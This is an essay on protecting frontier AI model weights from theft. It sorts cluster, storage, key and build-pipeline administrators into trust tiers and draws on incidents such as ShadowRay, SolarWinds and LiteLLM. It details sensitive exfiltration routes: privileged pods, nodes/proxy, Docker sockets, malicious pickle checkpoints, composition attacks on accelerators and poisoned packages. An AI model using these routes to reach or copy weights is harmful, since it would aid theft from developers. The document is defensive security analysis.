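Other permissions reach beyond the namespace. Someone who can create a privileged pod, which runs with few of the usual restrictions, can gain control of the node. Someone with unrestricted permission to create storage volumes can make one that exposes the node's disk, including data from other containers and the credentials of the node's system services. The nodes/proxy permission lets its holder run commands in every pod on a node without the audit log recording them. Even the "get" version allows this, but it sounds read-only, so a reviewer could easily mistake it for a harmless monitoring permission.

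A third group of permissions lets users increase their own power by creating roles with more rights than they have, impersonating other users, or approving certificates in the name of a system component. Someone who controls an admission webhook, an outside service that checks each new object before the cluster accepts it, can read, and possibly alter, every object sent to it. Accounts in the system:masters group are the most powerful. They bypass every permission check, and an administrator cannot limit them by removing their roles.

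Job titles are therefore a poor guide to who belongs in the top tier. A developer has to search the cluster for these permissions, including those held by service accounts, and remove or narrow most of them. The Kubernetes guidance recommends security standards that block privileged pods, and suggests that administrators create storage volumes and let ordinary users only claim them. With these limits, a researcher who starts pods in her own namespace can reach only what that namespace can reach, but cluster administrators will still have a way to reach the weights.

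These administrators may belong in tier zero even under the narrow view. If the developer runs its identity provider or key management service on the same cluster, anyone with root on a node that hosts the service controls it. A developer that prefers the narrow view should at least run those services elsewhere.

### Slurm and Ray

In Slurm, a controller schedules jobs and a background program on each node starts them. According to the *Quick Start Administrator Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, the program on each node must run as root because it starts and manages users' jobs. SchedMD recommends running the controller under an ordinary service account, which limits the damage an intruder can do on the controller's own machine. But that account still belongs in the same tier as root on the nodes, because the programs there start jobs on the controller's instructions.

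Slurm's components authenticate one another with a secret key, which by default is the same on every node. SchedMD warns that researchers who submit jobs from workstations where they have root can read the key and run jobs as root on the cluster. A developer that allows this has made each of those researchers a cluster administrator. It can avoid the problem by having them submit jobs from shared login machines where they don't have root. Root on an unimportant test node probably gives the same access, since that node has the same key. To protect some nodes more strictly than others, a developer would need to put them in a separate cluster with its own key.

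SchedMD's *User Permissions* also describes three kinds of privileged Slurm user. An administrator can change anything on the controller, as root can, and so belongs in the top tier. An operator can edit any user or account in Slurm's database and appoint other operators. A coordinator can add users to one account, which in Slurm means a group whose jobs share limits, and can cancel that group's jobs. Operators and coordinators can usually stay in a lower tier. But if an account's members can run jobs on nodes that hold weights, anyone who can add members to that account has a path to the weights.

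Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many machines, has fewer internal boundaries. According to Ray's *Security*, Ray runs whatever code it receives, does not isolate jobs in the same cluster from each other and has no access controls for the developers who use it. Its maintainers leave security to the surrounding network and tell users who need isolation to run separate clusters. Since version 2.52.0, Ray has been able to require a token from anyone who connects. The token does not limit what users can do once they are connected, and the maintainers say that it does not replace network isolation.

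Ray now also offers sandboxes, which put a barrier between untrusted code and the node's operating system. The maintainers designed them mainly for AI-written code. A sandbox restricts only the code someone puts into it, so a researcher can still run her own code outside it. If any job on a Ray cluster loads weights, a developer should therefore treat everyone who can submit jobs there as having access to those weights.

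### ShadowRay and the attacks that followed

In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay. Since late 2023, intruders had been submitting jobs, without needing a password, to Ray servers that their owners had left open to the internet. They used the servers to mine cryptocurrency, stole secrets, and copied data from running AI workloads. Public vulnerability databases list the missing password check as a flaw. Ray's maintainers dispute this because they never meant Ray to run outside a tightly controlled network, and they have not directly fixed it.

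Oligo found a second campaign, by different attackers, in early November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that it may have started in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to run their software on every working node in a cluster. They limited their processor use to about 60 percent and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. In one case, a connection that let them type commands stayed open for 22 hours. They distributed their software from an account on GitLab, a code-hosting site, and moved to GitHub within days of GitLab removing the account. When they lost their GitHub account too, they opened another the same day.

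Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. That count includes decoys meant to attract attackers, and it does not measure how many servers the attackers broke into. Oligo sells software that protects such systems, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The attackers' methods are stronger evidence, because they show that someone who can submit a job to a Ray cluster can use the cluster's ordinary functions to take over all of it.

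A frontier developer probably keeps its clusters off the public internet. But if it relies on network isolation alone, an intruder who takes over one machine inside the network is in the same position as the ShadowRay attackers. Another flaw in Ray can let an intruder in. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* describes how a malicious website or advertisement can use a developer's browser to run commands on her machine if she is running Ray on it. An attacker can use the same flaw against other Ray servers nearby on the network. Ray 2.52.0 fixes the flaw, but attackers were still exploiting it nine months after its disclosure in November 2025. On August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies three days to patch Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after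 a flaw in the Ray AI*.

### The layers beneath the operating system

Some administrators can control a node without having an account on it. If the node is a virtual machine, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a physical computer) can normally read its memory. Most servers also have a management controller, a separate computer that staff use to restart the server, update its firmware (its built-in software) or start it with a different operating system. Under the clean source principle, whoever administers the hypervisor or the management controller belongs in the same tier as root on the node.

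The software that connects containers to accelerators has similar power. NVIDIA's *Container-as-a-Service*, part of a reference design for companies that rent out GPUs, describes programs called operators that automate this work on a Kubernetes cluster. One installs the GPU drivers and the container runtime, the software that starts containers. Another manages the firmware of network cards that have their own processors. A GPU driver runs with at least as much power as root, so an engineer who can change which driver the operator installs can run code on every GPU node in the cluster.

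Containers are a weak boundary if they can control the runtime. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) describes an intruder who broke into a container running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The container had access to the Docker socket, which programs use to control the runtime, and anyone who can use it effectively has root on the machine. The ransomware was built to encrypt about 180 types of file across the whole machine, including the common checkpoint formats. The security company Sysdig, which investigated, saw only one such attack and found no sign that anyone had copied data out. A thief with the same access could have copied the checkpoints instead of encrypting them, so any program with access to the runtime's socket belongs in the same tier as root.

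Some of these administrators may not work for the developer. NVIDIA lists three arrangements for a cluster's orchestration control plane: the provider that rents out the machines runs it, a separate software company does, or the customer (here, the developer) does. In the first two, the outside company's administrators have much the same path to the weights as the developer's own. In the third, the provider still controls the hardware and perhaps the hypervisor.

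### Whether confidential computing lets these administrators drop a tier

All of these paths depend on the weights being readable on a machine that someone else controls. Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights unreadable to whoever controls the machine. If it works, the developer can let people administer nodes without trusting them with the weights.

The fullest recent description of what AI accelerators would need comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It is a preliminary draft by a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from AI developers. The draft is aimed at SL5, a level above the attacker assumed here, but many of the gaps it identifies matter at SL4 too. The process works roughly as follows:

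1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each accelerator, which the host (the machine around it) cannot read.
2. When the accelerator starts, it records measurements of its firmware, which are short codes that change if the firmware changes.
3. It signs these measurements with a protected key and sends them to whoever holds the weights. This is called attestation.
4. The holder checks the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list. If they match, it sends the weights in a form only that accelerator can decrypt.
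5. The accelerator blocks the host from its memory before decrypting the weights, and encrypts any results before they leave.

Someone with root on the host can then copy only encrypted data, and starting another program under the job's name no longer helps them, because the key goes only to approved software on approved hardware. Large models run on many accelerators, so Thiergart and colleagues also require encryption on the links between them, where someone could otherwise read the weights in transit.

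Current products cover only part of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a secure enclave in the server's main processor, a protected area that the machine's administrators are not supposed to be able to read. This can still keep out root, but the secrecy of the weights now also depends on the hardware and firmware of a second chip, and a flaw in the enclave may make them readable again. Thiergart and colleagues would prefer the accelerator to control its own memory, and they cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design whose security does not depend on the processor at all.

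Physical attacks are a bigger obstacle, because makers of commercial accelerators do not design their confidential computing to withstand them. A state could recruit a data-center technician, so technicians cannot move down a tier when cluster administrators do. The draft requires tamper protection for the chips and the presence of two authorized people in any area that holds protected systems. A developer needs both protections if an administrator could also get into the building.

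There is also a problem with attesting to software one piece at a time. An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small operations, and a developer might approve each of them because none leaks weights on its own. But an intruder who controls the host may be able to combine them in an order that does. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. A simple calculation shows why an approved operation can be risky. One layer of a model multiplies its input by a table of weights:

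output = weights × input

If the input is 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, the output is the first column of the table. An intruder who could choose inputs and see raw outputs could therefore copy the table one column at a time, using the same operation the model uses to answer questions.

Thiergart and colleagues propose two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, or the developer could combine many operations into larger blocks and check that no sequence of these blocks leaks data. They list as an open question whether either would be practical for training, serving or studying models. Serving is probably the easiest case, since a finished model repeats much the same operations for every request. Researchers change their code all day, but the most protected part of the draft's design requires every program to be tested and signed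 before it can run, and prohibits interactive coding.

### Which roles would fall and which would rise

If confidential computing worked as intended, several groups of administrators could move down, but others would gain a path to the weights.

| Role | Path to the weights today | Place if confidential computing works |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators with root on a node | Can read memory and use the job's credentials | Down one tier |
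| Scheduler and orchestration administrators | Can run a program beside the job or as the job | Down one tier, if they cannot approve software |
| Hypervisor and management-controller administrators | Can control the machine from beneath its operating system | Down one tier, unless they can also reach the hardware |
| Driver and runtime maintainers | Supply software that runs with root's power | Down only if their software runs outside the protected environment |
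| Data-center technicians | Can reach the chips and memory | No change |
| Authors of the attestation policy | None from this role | Up to the top tier |
| Staff who sign code for the accelerators | May be able to release code that runs beside the weights | Top tier |
| Firmware signers at the chipmaker | Can supply altered firmware | Top tier, though they work for another company |

The attestation policy is the list of software measurements that the key holder accepts. Someone who can add an entry can approve a program that copies the weights out, and the accelerator will run it in its protected memory. The people who sign the developer's own code have similar power. At the invented developer, twelve cluster administrators might leave the top tier and perhaps four or five policy authors and signers join it. The policy authors and signers change their systems less often than cluster administrators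 do, so requiring two people to approve every change would be easier. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorized people to approve sensitive operations on models or on the keys that protect them.

A developer cannot supervise the people who sign firmware at the chipmaker as it would its own staff. The draft's accelerators reject firmware that the chipmaker has not signed, even when root tries to load it. But whoever holds the chipmaker's signing key can produce firmware that switches off memory isolation and falsifies attestation. The developer can refuse to send weights to any firmware version it has not approved, but that works only if the firmware measurements are accurate.

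Moving cluster administrators down one tier is also safer than removing their special controls altogether. If confidential computing were the only barrier, a single unknown flaw could let every demoted administrator reach the weights again, so RAND's advice to keep two independent layers of defense applies here. The draft's second barrier is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the protected area. At 100 kilobytes per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about 116 days to copy. The administrators could also still stop a training run or delete its results, because encryption does not prevent either.

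Repair work may be the biggest difficulty in practice. When a large training run fails, engineers often need to look at what was in memory. If the developer gives them an emergency mode that makes protected memory readable, anyone who can switch it on belongs in the top tier. If several engineers use it each week, moving them to a lower tier would be hard to justify.

Thiergart and colleagues note that hardware security features take years to develop and that suitable accelerators may not be available in time. Until such accelerators are available, the people who control nodes and orchestration belong in the top tier wherever readable weights are in memory. A developer can keep that group small by using a separate cluster for its most valuable models, with its own administrators, authentication keys and physical machines. People who run only the other clusters can then stay in a lower tier,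 provided their clusters and the separate one don't share a driver installer, a management network or a build system that can change both.

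## Checkpoint storage and encryption keys

A training job saves copies of the model's weights to storage several times a day, and the copies remain after the job ends. An administrator who can read that storage can copy the model without accessing the training cluster, unless the developer encrypts the files and doesn't give her access to the key.

### How a model becomes thousands of files

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so the training software splits it into shards and places them on different chips. At each checkpoint, the nodes write their shards at the same time. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) describes checkpoints of hundreds to thousands of files. The data moves from the chips through the node's memory and local disk to a parallel file system, which spreads it over many servers so that many machines can use it at once.

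Each shard of a checkpoint contains only part of the model, but a storage administrator can see all the shards. A thief could use them without a copy of the original cluster. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes software that reloads a sharded checkpoint on a different number of GPUs. Some training setups join the shards automatically, including one described in *What Broke & Why* (2026) that merges them into a usable model at every save.

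A checkpoint that can restart training also contains optimizer state, the running averages that the software uses to adjust each weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the size for a model with 70 billion weights:

70 billion weights × 3 numbers per weight × 4 bytes = 840 gigabytes

Only one of the three numbers is the weight itself, so the weights take up 280 gigabytes. A thief who rounds each weight to 4 bits has to copy only 35 gigabytes.

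### A run with 523 checkpoints

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-weight model, on a cluster of 504 GPUs in late 2025. In 55 days the cluster saved 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 terabytes each, roughly one every 2.2 hours during the main phase of training. The shared storage grew from 450 to 963 terabytes, mostly because checkpoints accumulated. All 523 would have taken up about 680 terabytes, so the operators probably kept most of them.

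The nodes also held copies of the model. The training setup divided 60 nodes into six groups of ten, each with a complete copy, so root access to all ten nodes in one group would have been enough to take the model. Each node reserved part of its memory for shards on their way to storage. When a job restarted, its nodes sometimes reused data that an earlier session had left in memory.

Five organizations operated the cluster: the model's developer, a cloud operator, Lablup (which supplied the scheduling software), NVIDIA, and the company that made the storage system. When a storage problem caused training to take more than eight hours to start, they diagnosed it jointly. Lablup describes their shared monitoring but not their file permissions, so the storage company's engineers may not have been able to read the checkpoints. But people who repair a storage system can often read the files on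 it, so a frontier developer has to find out whether its own suppliers can read its checkpoints.

### Every copy brings its own administrators

Developers keep extra copies of checkpoints because hardware fails often. According to Google Cloud, a large cluster may have a failure every few hours and need up to 30 minutes to recover from an older checkpoint. Keeping copies in several places increased the useful work from one job on 35,000 chips by 6.59 percent.

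Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* describes a system in which a training job saves each checkpoint to its node's memory. A program on the node then copies checkpoints to other nodes and, at intervals of at least 30 minutes, to a cloud storage bucket. *TierCheck* (2026) describes a similar design that can save a 20-billion-weight model every five training steps.

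The copying program has its own service account, which can read and write everything in the bucket, so anyone who can run a program under that account can read all the backups. An optional setting also gives read access to the default account for the project's machines, and some of those machines may have nothing to do with training. The software never deletes a backup from the bucket, and Google's example cleanup command keeps monthly and yearly backups forever.

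| Copy | Purpose | Who can read it if it is unencrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Node memory or local disk | Fast saves and restarts | Anyone with root on the node |
| Another node's memory | Recovery when one node fails | Anyone with root on the second node |
| Shared file system | Main store during training | Storage administrators, perhaps the supplier's support staff, and often anyone with root on a connected node |
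| Cloud bucket | Recovery when the cluster loses its own copies | Cloud storage administrators and every program account with access |
| Snapshot, a frozen view of the storage at one moment | Undoing mistakes | Anyone who can open or restore snapshots, even after someone deletes the original |
| Replica at another site | Recovery when a data center fails | The second site's administrators |
| Backup archive | Recovery from deletion or sabotage | Backup administrators |

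Root access on a connected node is dangerous because many file systems rely on the node to identify users. Solar Open's cluster used NFS, a common way to share files over a network. In a widespread configuration, an NFS server accepts whatever user identity a node reports, so someone with root on one node can read other users' checkpoints, including those from runs that ended months ago.

If a developer with secret weights shares storage with other projects, it has to trust even more people, because everyone who administers the file system for those projects is included. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a Swiss team that shared a file system with unrelated work. This slowed their training, but they had no weights to hide because they were building an open model.

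### What encryption changes

Encrypting a checkpoint usually involves two keys:

1. The job creates a random data key and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
2. The key management service encrypts the data key with a master key, which stays inside the service.
3. The job stores the encrypted checkpoint and the encrypted data key together.
4. To load the checkpoint, a job sends the encrypted data key to the service. If the key policy allows that job's identity to decrypt, the service returns a usable data key.

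Once checkpoints are encrypted, a storage administrator can copy everything in the store without being able to read the weights. Anyone who can edit the key policy can read them, as can every identity that the policy allows to decrypt. Cluster administrators can still read them too, because they can run a program under the identity of a job that the policy allows to decrypt.

Many storage services offer to handle encryption and decryption themselves, decrypting each file as they send it out. This protects the weights from someone who steals a disk, but it stops a storage administrator only if the service also checks whether she may use the key. If the service checks only her permission to read the file, she can grant herself that permission and receive the decrypted weights.

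The developer also cannot require a person to approve every decryption. The Solar Open cluster could restart failed jobs automatically, typically within 11 minutes, including at night and on weekends, and a job that restarts this way needs standing permission to decrypt. The developer can limit that permission to the last few checkpoints, so that a thief with the job's token cannot open the whole archive, but the thief usually wants the newest checkpoint. An alarm that goes off when something requests decryption and no job is starting may help more. The cluster started about three large sessions a day, so such a request would have been easy to notice.

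### Separate administrators, or one who holds both roles

The hypothetical developer from earlier has 27 people in its top tier, including six storage administrators. Suppose it puts three other people in charge of the encryption keys, and neither group can change the other's permissions. An intruder with a storage administrator's account then gets files he can't read, while one with a key administrator's account can give himself permission to decrypt but has no files. The six storage administrators can therefore leave the top tier and the three key administrators should join it, which reduces it to 24 people. The key administrators belong there because the developer will probably be less careful with encrypted files, and an intruder may find a copy somewhere.

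Encrypting checkpoints protects the weights from storage administrators only if they can't use a job that decrypts the checkpoints to get the weights. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has long saved checkpoints in a Python format called pickle, which can contain commands as well as numbers. If a storage administrator replaced a checkpoint with an altered one, the next job to load it might run her commands and send her the decrypted weights. Recent versions of PyTorch block such commands by default, and another format, safetensors, stores only numbers and their descriptions. The job should also reject any checkpoint without a valid signature from an earlier job.

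Now suppose the same developer keeps its checkpoints and keys in one cloud account, and one administrator has the Owner role over all of it. An intruder who steals her session can add himself to the key policy and the storage's access list, then download the newest checkpoint. Encryption stays on throughout, so an auditor who checked only that setting would find nothing wrong. The intruder could do this even if none of the six storage administrators had access to the keys.

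The developer can fix this by moving the keys to its own key hardware or to a second cloud account with different administrators, and by requiring multiparty authorization for changes to the key policy. If staff sign in to both accounts through the same identity provider, its administrators can still give themselves both roles.

The key administrators can also destroy a key, which makes every checkpoint encrypted with it unreadable. Deleting a key should therefore require a second person too. But deleting keys is useful for old backups, because the developer can make forgotten encrypted copies unreadable without finding them.

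The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes a checkpoint as both a means of recovery and a portable copy of the model, and finds that existing standards don't sufficiently cover access to checkpoint systems. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, but applies the label "Tier-0" to the management network. That distinction is reasonable when storage administrators don't control the encryption keys, because a storage administrator who has the keys can read the weights as easily as a cluster administrator can.

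### RAND's rules for storage and copying

At SL2, RAND requires 256-bit encryption, with the keys stored in a key management system. Researchers may still copy weights between servers, but every copy must meet the same rules. The developer must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search for them. Some of these violations will be accidental. *What Broke & Why* warns that a folder that appears to be on network storage may be on a node's local disk, so an engineer can save a checkpoint there without knowing it.

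SL3 allows weights to be stored in a small number of centrally managed locations, such as one each for training, research and production, and staff cannot simply add another. Each deliberate full copy, for example to set up a new data center, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The developer sets the number of copies in advance and records each copy. Weights and keys must also stay off machines that run less secure software, but this rule does not itself require different people to administer the weights and the keys.

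No executive could approve 523 saves in 55 days, so the approval has to cover the place where a job saves its checkpoints. Changing the setting for that place should need the same approval as making a full copy. In Google's system, for example, the name of the backup bucket is one line in a configuration file. Someone who can change that line and give the copying program access to another bucket could create a new collection of full copies without asking anyone.

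At SL4, RAND recommends keeping the weights in a physically separate setup, which may be one device or a whole data center. Hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, restricts how much data can leave. RAND suggests limiting the total outflow across all connections to about 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, so copying out all the weights would take 20 years.

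A thief may not need a full copy. RAND points out that 4-bit versions of a model work fairly well, and that even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous if the model consists of many specialized parts. In its SL3 guidance on output limits, RAND therefore advises assuming that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory, which lowers the annual limit to 5 gigabytes. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits highly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work.

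With a limit this low, Solar Open's 1.3 terabytes of checkpoints every two hours could never leave the protected setup. The main checkpoint store therefore has to be inside it, and a cloud bucket outside cannot receive routine backups. RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not meet the SL4 requirements. RAND separately lists regular backups of weights in secure locations among its recommended controls. To make those backups while respecting the limit, a developer would probably need a second protected site and a guarded, approved way to carry encrypted copies there.

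At SL4, RAND recommends that the protected hardware generate the key to the weights and never release it. No key administrator could then leak the key, but if that hardware failed, nobody could open a backup that depended on that key. The developer would have to encrypt the backup for a second protected device before the first one broke.

### Intermediate, fine-tuned and compressed checkpoints

A checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as capable as the final model. A thief who also has its optimizer state and enough computing power can finish the training. The checkpoint may also be easier to misuse than the final model, since developers usually add safety training near the end. Engineers have good reasons to want looser rules for intermediate checkpoints, since there are hundreds of them, most become obsolete within hours, and early ones perform much worse than the finished model.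 But deleting most early checkpoints is probably better than keeping them in a second, less secure store.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. If it changes the whole model, the result is another full copy, which needs the same protection as the original even if it came from a minor experiment. Some methods save only a small file of adjustments, called an adapter. Researchers can usually keep an adapter in a lower tier because it is of little use without the original weights.

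A compressed checkpoint may be a thief's best target, even though it is less accurate, because he can copy it several times faster and run it on cheaper machines. A 4-bit version of a frontier model therefore belongs in the same tier as the full one. A much smaller model that the developer trained to imitate the large one doesn't need strict controls if it can do little more than models anyone can download. In that case, the controls would slow researchers down and protect almost nothing.

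The developer should therefore grade a checkpoint by what a thief could do with it, regardless of its file size or name. Anyone who can mark a checkpoint as harmless can move it out of the protected store, so the safest default is to put every new checkpoint in the top tier and require a second person to approve any move to a lower one.

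## Build pipelines and the code that runs beside the weights

If a job is allowed to decrypt a checkpoint, an engineer who can change the job's code can take the weights without an account on the node, the checkpoint store or the key management service. She can add a few lines to the program that loads the model. The next time someone starts the job, those lines run with the job's credentials and can read the weights in memory.

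For a thief, being able to change the code that runs beside the weights is about as useful as having root on the node, but slower. Root can read memory immediately, while a code change takes effect only when a job picks it up. That may take minutes on an inference server that updates itself, or weeks on a long training run. Most pipeline defenses depend on this delay, which gives other people a chance to spot the change and block it. But if no one does, the code can keep running after the developer disables the account that submitted it, until someone finds it.

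### From a commit to a running job

Suppose an engineer fixes a bug in the program that loads checkpoints for training. She saves the change to the company's repository as a commit, and a colleague reviews it. A build runner, a machine that compiles and tests code, packages the program and everything it needs into a container image and uploads it to a registry, which stores images for the clusters. A deployment system then has the orchestrator run the image as a job, which loads the weights.

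| Step | Who can alter the code alone, unless a rule prevents it |
|---|---|
| Commit | The engineer, or anyone using her session |
| Review | Repository administrators, who can turn off the review rule or force a change through |
| Outside packages | The maintainers of every package the build downloads, and anyone who can write to the company's package mirror |
| Base image | The team that maintains the image on which other teams build theirs |
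| Build runner | The runner's administrators, and anyone whose code ran there earlier if the runner keeps files between builds |
| Registry | Anyone who can replace an image or move its label |
| Deployment | Anyone who can choose which image the job uses |
| Start of the job | Anyone who can edit its start-up command or supply a file that it executes |

A package mirror is a company's internal copy of a public collection such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Without a mirror, or with one that copies new releases automatically, a build may run code that a stranger published an hour ago. RAND cites an attack on the test versions of PyTorch, in which a malicious PyPI package took the place of one of PyTorch's own components and stole data from machines that installed it. A base image can spread a change even more widely, because every team that rebuilds on top of it gets the change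 without editing anything.

The registry is easier to secure. If a job specifies its image by a label such as "stable", anyone who can move that label controls what the job runs. If the job instead specifies the image's digest, a short code computed from its contents, the node will detect any substitution by a registry administrator.

Code in notebooks, documents where researchers write code and run it piece by piece, skips nearly all of these steps. It goes from the researcher's browser to the node without a commit, a review or a build. Researchers also share notebooks, and RAND notes that malicious ones on Google's Colab service could steal files from the Google Drive of anyone who ran them. If a notebook runs under an identity that can open checkpoints, a malicious one could steal the checkpoints.

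### Checkpoint files that run code

Checkpoints in the pickle format can run code too, because a pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object. One of these instructions makes Python find a named function and call it with arguments from the file. Normally the function assembles a table of numbers, but an attacker can instead name one that runs operating-system commands. These commands run while the file is loading, before the researcher has seen any of the numbers.

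Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default calls only functions on an approved list when it loads a file. Programmers can turn this restriction off, for example to open an old file. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed a flaw in earlier versions that let a file run commands even with the restriction on.

The safetensors format avoids this problem for the weights, but some models come with their own Python files, which popular loading libraries will run if the user allows it. A developer can convert outside models to safetensors on a machine that has no access to the developer's own weights. Anyone who can place an executable file where a job will load it belongs in the same tier as someone who can change the job's code.

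### SolarWinds, LiteLLM and Axios

The best-known attack on a build pipeline hit SolarWinds, which makes network monitoring software. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian foreign intelligence put malware on its build server. When a build started, the malware swapped in an altered source file, then restored the original afterward. The repository looked clean, so SolarWinds signed the tampered program with its real certificate. About 18,000 customers received the tampered updates, which went out from March 2020. RAND lists Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon among those affected, and notes that the attackers later forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the tampered updates that December.

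A more recent attack hit LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs call many companies' AI models through one interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), its maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build pipeline. The attackers apparently used stolen credentials to upload two altered versions directly to PyPI on March 24, 2026, without changing the source repository. These versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. On a training cluster, a stolen Kubernetes token might give access to the checkpoint store.

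The second version also included a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the malicious code could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM. In *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, describes the malware spreading to Kubernetes clusters.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. The maintainers estimate about 40 minutes. Integrity360, a security vendor, reports in *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) that the packages were discovered 69 minutes after the first upload and quarantined almost three hours after it. The maintainers tell anyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00 UTC that day, more than five hours after the upload, to check their systems. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) states that the maintainers and PyPI had deleted the packages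 by then. A company checking its own builds should use the longest of these periods.

The quick discovery was partly luck. According to Integrity360, a bug in the malware crashed a FutureSearch machine. A state would probably test its code more carefully. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because its build used fixed versions of every package.

A week later, an attack on Axios, a JavaScript library, reached OpenAI's process for signing Mac applications. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026) reports that attackers took over a maintainer's npm account and published two versions with a backdoor for Windows, macOS and Linux. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group. SecurityWeek reports that the packages were available for only a few hours. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its signing workflow, which had access to the signing certificate,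 downloaded and ran one of the backdoored versions on March 31.

A thief with that certificate could have made fake applications that appeared to come from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not seen this happen (Axios the news outlet is unrelated to the library). OpenAI revoked the certificate anyway. The workflow signed desktop applications, so the incident did not by itself give attackers a way to reach the weights. But the workflow ran the malicious version of the library on the day the attackers published it, which suggests that it was fetching new releases automatically. A developer that signed its cluster code this way would give strangers' code access to one of its most important keys.

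### The whole pipeline or only its last steps

Some security teams would put the whole pipeline in tier zero, and the SolarWinds and LiteLLM cases support them. SolarWinds' signing step worked correctly but signed a program that had already been tampered with. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM apparently got in through a scanner, which few companies would guard as strictly as a signing key. The clean source principle requires everything that feeds the signing step to be as trustworthy as the signing step.

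Including the whole pipeline in the highest tier would add too many people, because everyone who commits code or chooses a package affects what gets signed. At the invented developer, it would put the eight pipeline administrators and probably all 60 researchers back in the tier. It would also include the maintainers of outside packages, whom the developer cannot vet or monitor. RAND points out that third-party code often makes up most of an organization's software.

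The alternative is to put only the signing and release steps in the top tier, and have them reject anything that someone altered earlier. The process would work roughly like this:

1. Two people approve a version of the source code, and the repository records their approval.
2. A newly created runner builds that version, using only packages whose digests are on a reviewed list.
3. The build service signs a record of the source, packages and instructions it used. Engineers call this record provenance.
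4. A second runner, with different administrators, repeats the build. If the two results differ, the process stops.
5. The release service signs the image, and every node refuses to run an image without that signature.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard that grades how far users can trust provenance. Level 1 requires only that provenance exist, and Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the code it is building, so that a compromised scanner running inside a build could not forge the provenance. RAND recommends Level 3 for all software at SL4.

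RAND also warns that the standard, as of 2024, falls far short of guaranteeing that software is secure. A program can meet Level 3 while depending on packages that do not, so the developer has to check every dependency separately. The provenance shows how a program was built, but the source code may still be malicious. No one formally verifies that a supplier meets the level it claims.

The repeated build protects against a compromised runner. It relies on the build being reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce an identical file. If an attacker uses one runner to alter the build, as at SolarWinds, its file won't match the other runner's. But if both runners download the same malicious package, their files will match. The list of approved packages therefore needs two-person review too. A waiting period of a few days for new releases would have kept out both the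 LiteLLM and Axios packages.

With all five steps in place, the administrators of a single runner or of the registry can stay out of the top tier, because nothing they alter on their own will run. The people who control the signing key, the review rule and the check on the nodes must still be in it. Suppose two of the invented developer's eight pipeline administrators also run the code repository. They could record a false approval, so they return to the top tier, which grows from 24 people to 26, still fewer than if it included all eight.

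A developer also has to make sure nobody changes the software after release. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping a read-only reference copy of all software that affects the weights' security and frequently comparing the running copies with it. This would catch an intruder who edited a program on a node. It wouldn't catch a program that was already malicious when the developer made the reference copy, or changes made through configuration tools if the administrators who run those tools also control the comparison.

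### Research code that changes every hour

These controls suit inference best. An inference fleet runs the same program on thousands of machines, and its engineers may release a new version a few times a week. It is therefore practical to have two people read each change and to build each version twice.

Researchers work differently. Suppose each of the invented developer's 60 researchers starts five jobs a day with altered code, and a careful review takes ten minutes:

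60 researchers × 5 changes × 10 minutes = 50 hours of review per day

That is more than six people's full-time work, and reviewers with that much to read would probably start approving code they had only skimmed. A waiting period would be worse. If a developer extended RAND's 24-hour delay to experiments, a researcher who needed each result before writing the next attempt would take ten days to make ten attempts.

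Research software is also hard to reproduce. Frameworks such as PyTorch can compile parts of a program on the node after the job starts, so some of the code that handles the weights doesn't exist when the developer signs the image. RAND recommends that at SL4 only thoroughly reviewed applications run on devices with access to the weights, and expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail such a review because they depend on so many other packages. Securing such a platform or building its own would take a developer a great deal of work.

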